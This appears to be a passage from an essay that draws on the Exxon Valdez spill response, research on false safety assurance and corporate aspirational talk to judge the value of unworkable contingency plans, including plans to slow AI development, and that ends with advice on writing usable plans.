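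Some precautions cost far more than others. A trigger agreed in advance costs almost nothing if it never goes off, whereas moving America's data centres to Mongolia would be among the most expensive precautions in history. Doubters could accept the first kind and refuse the second. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes only policies that cost little or would bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never became important. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends a consortium to develop verification tools and a fully verifiable data centre. Building the data centre would show how much of Plan A's equipment works, and would not commit anyone to the treaty.

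### The American case against brakes

The Trump administration has a different objection. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead. According to Newsday (2026), the version he signed less than two weeks later lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if developers agree. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

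The case against a slowdown and new safety rules has three parts. First, if only America slowed down, China would take the lead, with military consequences. Second, safety rules could protect the companies that are already ahead. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting these companies use safety worries to lobby for such a "moat", and his agency is investigating several of them. Third, existing laws can be used to punish companies that do harm.

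The argument about China is a strong one against America slowing down alone, and most supporters of pacing agree. It doesn't apply to a slowdown that China accepts and America can verify, which is what Plan A describes, though an administration might reasonably doubt that such a deal would hold when its own designers give it even odds. The worry about a moat deserves more attention, because the companies proposing to coordinate their pace would benefit from keeping others out. Existing law helps least, because it works after someone has been harmed, and a company that doubles the speed of its research may have broken no law.

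MacAskill and Moorhouse's first suggestion for slowing an intelligence explosion is that the leading country build a large enough lead to slow down safely at the critical moment. IFP also wants to extend the American lead to gain time. The administration is already pursuing this lead. The disagreement is over whether it would ever give up some of the lead to slow down, and a government that had ruled out slowing AI development would have no plan for doing that.

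The next official document, a report from Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", may show whether that has changed. Trump announced the force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, in late October, the force was due to discuss how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double once between the announcement and the report.

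## What an unworkable plan is good for, and how plans become usable

Plans to deliver the mail after a general nuclear war could not have worked, and nobody can yet carry out most of the plans for slowing AI down. But writing such plans isn't necessarily harmful, or even a waste of time.

Guillén noticed that Clarke wavered on whether fantasy documents have any effect. In some parts of the book Clarke seems to think they have none, because the organisations that write them go on working as before. Towards the end he argues that these organisations become less vigilant and miss chances to learn, and that prevention suffers once people believe an effective response is ready. Guillén suspected that the second view was right but wanted a clearer and better supported answer. Clarke wasn't against planning itself, and he described several disasters that realistic planning had made less severe.

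### How a plan can do harm

A plan could plausibly make an organization less vigilant, but this is hard to prove. Alyeska disbanded its full-time spill team, perhaps because having a plan had made it complacent, or perhaps just to save money. It is even harder to tell whether a plan kept people from learning, because the evidence would be questions they never asked.

Weaker prevention is easier to reason about. Suppose a plan reduces the damage from each accident by a share *r*, but people who rely on it become careless and accidents become *f* times as frequent. Average damage then changes by a factor of *f*(1 − *r*), so the plan helps only if *f* is below 1/(1 − *r*). Alyeska promised to recover 65 per cent of the oil from a large spill. At that rate, the plan would have reduced average damage even if it had made spills 2.8 times as common. Crews recovered about 14 per cent, and at that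 rate 17 per cent more spills would have cancelled the benefit. Unrecovered oil is only a rough measure of damage, and nobody has measured *f* for Alaska. But when a plan barely works, even a small increase in accidents can make it do net harm.

A plan can also do harm by helping a dangerous project get permission, even before it makes anyone careless. How much harm it does depends on what the regulator would have done without the plan. Alaska was unlikely to close a terminal it depended on because of two unconvincing pages about a large spill, but it might have demanded more tugs.

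### Safety work that reassures without informing

The best evidence for harm comes from research on safety checks. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe activities that increase people's confidence in a system's safety more than their knowledge of its problems. They used official investigations of four accidents to list the safety activities that came before each one, then excluded those that were never carried out, had changed someone's mind, were not meant as checks or had nothing to do with the accident.

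One case was the battery in Boeing's 787 airliner. Its maker drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The supplier of the power system used the maker's figures, Boeing used the supplier's, and government inspectors reviewed the result knowing that all three had found the battery safe. A cell was estimated to vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. In January 2013 batteries failed on two aircraft, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, a rate nearly 400,000 times the estimate.

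On the Deepwater Horizon rig, the crew checked the cement seal in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe to see whether it would rise again. It rose repeatedly. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect" and ran a different test on a smaller pipe. They accepted that result even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high, and the well blew out.

An Australian programme that paid for home insulation in 2009 bears most directly on Clarke's question. In February, installers warned officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil. Officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the risk register they completed in April left out training and workplace safety. Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them by electrocution after someone used metal staples with the foil. The consultants later said that they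 had only run the workshops and that the department had supplied the knowledge of the risks. The department said it had hired them as experts. The assessment was worse than having none, because it removed a concern that installers had already raised.

Rae and Alexander chose accidents with long official reports and did not compare the failed checks with similar ones that found a fault in time. They call their claims about causes cautious hypotheses. They studied safety checks, so applying their findings to contingency plans is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the conditions they blame also surround many plans. People already believe the system is safe, they care more about complying with a rule than finding a problem, and they have no time or money to fix what they might find. Rae and Alexander call safety activities "risk enablers as well as risk controls", since a project can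 go ahead once the activity is complete.

### A bad plan and a good response

Eriksson and McConnell challenge the assumption that a plan largely determines how a response turns out. In her thesis, Eriksson lists the other influences they discuss: how familiar the crisis is, how leaders make decisions under stress, how the organisation works, what volunteers do, and how rivals use the crisis against those in charge. Both still consider planning an essential task for public authorities.

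They support this with theory rather than with data on how often good plans lead to good responses. Their argument convincingly answers anyone who blames a failed response on the plan alone, but it doesn't cover harm done earlier, when a regulator grants a licence or a company spends less on prevention.

Eriksson and McConnell add that a plan can succeed before a crisis by easing public fear. That is a benefit when the danger is small or people can do nothing about it. But residents near a proposed reactor can oppose the licence or move away, and false reassurance may dissuade them from doing either.

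### What people learn by planning

Many emergency planners say that planning matters more than the document. People who plan together learn who has the buses and whom to call, and they keep that knowledge even if the plan is useless.

Eriksson agrees, but her own research shows that this benefit can easily fail to appear. In January 2005 a storm named Gudrun blew down 75 million cubic metres of trees in Sweden and left 340,000 homes without power. Eriksson interviewed eight people involved in the planning or the response in the worst-affected municipality, which had started preparing for crises beforehand. The responders did not use that preparation and worked as they had during a flood about six months earlier. The small group that did the planning had not shared it with others, and it did not suit the storm.

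Eriksson and a colleague, Jerry Nilsson, also used interviews with twelve employees in six municipalities. In some of these places, only a few people knew about the planning. Most of the twelve were planners, who had little reason to understate how many people knew about their work.

Responding to the flood did help the municipality with the storm, since it had to do some of the same things both times, such as keeping residents informed. Disaster researchers separate needs created by the hazard, such as clearing fallen trees, from needs created by the response, such as coordinating helpers. Planning for the response's needs can be worthwhile even if nobody can control the event, provided that the people who will respond take part. LILCO wrote its evacuation plan without Suffolk County, so the county's police learned little from the process.

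### Promises that outsiders can enforce

Research on corporate social responsibility offers another defence. Companies often announce environmental or ethical goals that they are far from meeting, and scholars call this aspirational talk. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) argues that the gap between words and actions can stimulate improvement. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) examines how a promise turns into action, starting from the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what people do by speaking and what follows from it. Announcing a recycling policy commits a company to it, but whether anyone recycles more depends on how employees, customers and campaigners respond, which the company can't control.

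Both articles are conceptual, but Lisa Koep's interviews with people who work on corporate responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States, summarised in Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*, provide some evidence. One executive said that public statements act as a "commitment device". The interviewees work in the field that produces such statements, so they may overrate the statements' effect. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), which is also conceptual, warns that if managers keep repeating claims that contradict what the company does, the tension can make people disengage.

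The defence works better for recycling than for oil spills. A company that promises to recycle half its waste and recycles only a fifth can do more next year, and anyone can follow its progress. Alyeska could not have worked up to its promise this way, because nobody knew how to keep it and nobody could observe the failure until a tanker ran aground.

A promise is useful to outsiders if they can check it before the disaster and have somewhere to complain. At Shoreham, LILCO had to put its drivers, routes and times in writing, and Suffolk County spent years challenging them in front of the regulator. The unworkable plan gave the plant's opponents something to fight, and the plant never went into commercial service. Likewise, because Anthropic had published its pledge to pause, critics could object when the company dropped it.

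### Prince William Sound after 1989

The tanker trade in Prince William Sound shows what it takes to replace a symbolic plan with real capacity. In July 1989, less than four months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Alyeska set up the Ship Escort/Response Vessel System, which sends tugs through the Sound with loaded tankers. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which requires tanker owners to plan for losing their whole cargo in bad weather and to secure the people and equipment for the response in advance, usually by contract. The Act also phased out single-hulled tankers by 2015 and required at least two exercises a year in the Sound.

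Alaska passed its own stricter law, which requires operators of the largest tankers to keep enough equipment in the region to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels within 72 hours. That is more than the *Exxon Valdez* spilled but only about a quarter of what it was carrying.

| | March 1989 | About twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Escort for loaded tankers | One vessel, through the Valdez Narrows | Two vessels, through the whole Sound |
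| Skimming equipment | Enough for 1,000 to 2,000 barrels | Rated for over 300,000 barrels in 72 hours |
| Storage for recovered oil | A barge not certified to take oil | Seven barges holding about 818,000 barrels |
| Boom | 7,000 feet for the response barge | More than 30 miles |
| Local fishing boats | No standing force | More than 300, with trained crews |

The fishing boats turned the improvised defence of Sawmill Bay into a regular part of the response, with contracts and practice.

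Congress blamed the spill partly on the complacency of industry and government, and wanted local people involved as a remedy. The oil industry, through Alyeska, therefore pays for a citizens' council that represents towns, Alaska Native communities, fishers and others. The council started with about $2 million a year and now receives roughly twice that. Its contract protects its independence and lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The council observes drills, reviews spill plans and pays for its own research, but it cannot stop a tanker.

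In the mid-1990s the oil companies, government agencies and local citizens jointly commissioned a risk assessment. The consultants estimated that the changes made by then had cut the risk of an oil spill by 75 per cent, and that further measures could cut the frequency of accidents by 68 per cent. One of those measures was a stronger tug at Hinchinbrook Entrance, where tankers leave the Sound for the Gulf of Alaska. The industry paid for that tug and later brought in five purpose-built ones. The percentages rested partly on expert judgement, but all the parties had contributed to the study, and it led to purchases.

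Since 1989, more than 13,000 loaded tankers have left Valdez, and none has had a major spill in the Sound. By the same arithmetic as for the 8,700 trips before the disaster, this record is consistent with a disaster on one trip in 4,300. Fewer tankers sail now because far less oil flows through the pipeline, and that would have lowered the risk even without reforms.

After scouting for ice in December 2009, the *Pathfinder*, one of the system's own tugs, ran onto Bligh Reef and leaked diesel. A 2007 study for the citizens' council estimated that more than a third of the time, tankers could sail through Hinchinbrook Entrance but crews could not recover spilled oil. The estimate for winter was nearly two-thirds of the time.

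The 72-hour clean-up is the most doubtful part of the new plan and may still be largely symbolic. It assumes that crews will recover far more oil than they usually have, and because Alaska treats the 300,000 barrels as a planning standard, a company would not break the rule just by recovering less. Escort tug crews, by contrast, can practise stopping and towing a real tanker on an ordinary day, and everyone can see whether they succeed. The industry made most of its progress by spending money to prevent a spill it still could not clean up.

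### Writing a usable plan

Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, want planners to allow for the partial or complete failure of their own organisation. They argue from the research literature and have not tested such a plan. Besides outside threats, planners would look for weaknesses inside the organisation, such as too little training, a plan too long to use, telephones that might fail and managers who have never made decisions while exhausted. Their proposal and the experience of Prince William Sound together suggest five instructions.

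1. State what you cannot do, in the same units as the promise. Alyeska could have written on its first page that it had equipment for a spill of 84,000 gallons and that a large tanker carried more than 50 million.
2. Pay for the response before the event. Planning for New Orleans stalled over $15,000 in travel costs. After an oil spill, the Coast Guard can draw at once on up to $50 million a year from a fund that a tax on oil helps to fill.
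3. Name who may act and what they may spend. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a tanker owner's plan has to identify a person with full authority to start the clean-up. Name a deputy as well, and make sure that both know.
4. Publish test results, including the failures and what changed because of them. Rae and Alexander suggest asking how often safety work leads to a change in design or operations. If ten drills have changed nothing, the drills are probably too easy.
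5. Set an expiry date. Alaska approves spill plans for five years at a time, but some events should end a plan's validity sooner. If the only response barge is in the repair yard, tankers shouldn't load. An AI company's plan could expire whenever the company trains a much more capable model.

Eriksson writes that such plans should be able to "fail gracefully". Planners can arrange for this by deciding beforehand what to give up first. For the conditions of 1989, the instructions to crews might have looked like this:

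| Situation | What the crews do |
|---|---|
| Loaded barge, daylight, calm water | Surround the tanker with boom and pump its remaining oil into another ship |
| No barge within five hours | Leave the main slick and take boom to the hatcheries in its path |
| Gales | Bring the boats in, work out where the oil is drifting and warn the villages |
| No telephones | Work down a list of places agreed in advance, using radio where possible |

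Even with all this, most of the oil would have been lost, but crews would have known when to stop trying to surround the ship, and the fishers would have had boom before they had to buy their own.

### Why organisations resist candour

According to Eriksson, political leaders and planners find it hard to admit weaknesses, especially in public. Some organisations that run critical services would increase their own risks by publishing their weak points, and others don't know what their weak points are. She thinks the culture would have to change across the whole society at once, which helps explain why it rarely does. Until then, a company that admits its weaknesses when its competitors don't will be the only one to suffer the political damage that Clarke described.

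Regulators could remove much of that disadvantage by asking every applicant the same question, such as how much oil would remain in the water after a response in ordinary winter weather. Inspectors could review the sensitive details in confidence while the public saw the total. The harder obstacle is that a truthful answer reopens the question of whether the activity should go ahead. When tankers began leaving Valdez in 1977, an honest estimate would have been that most of the oil from a large spill would not be recovered. Alaskans might still have accepted the tankers, but they would have had a strong argument for requiring double hulls and two escort vessels per tanker before the 1989 spill.
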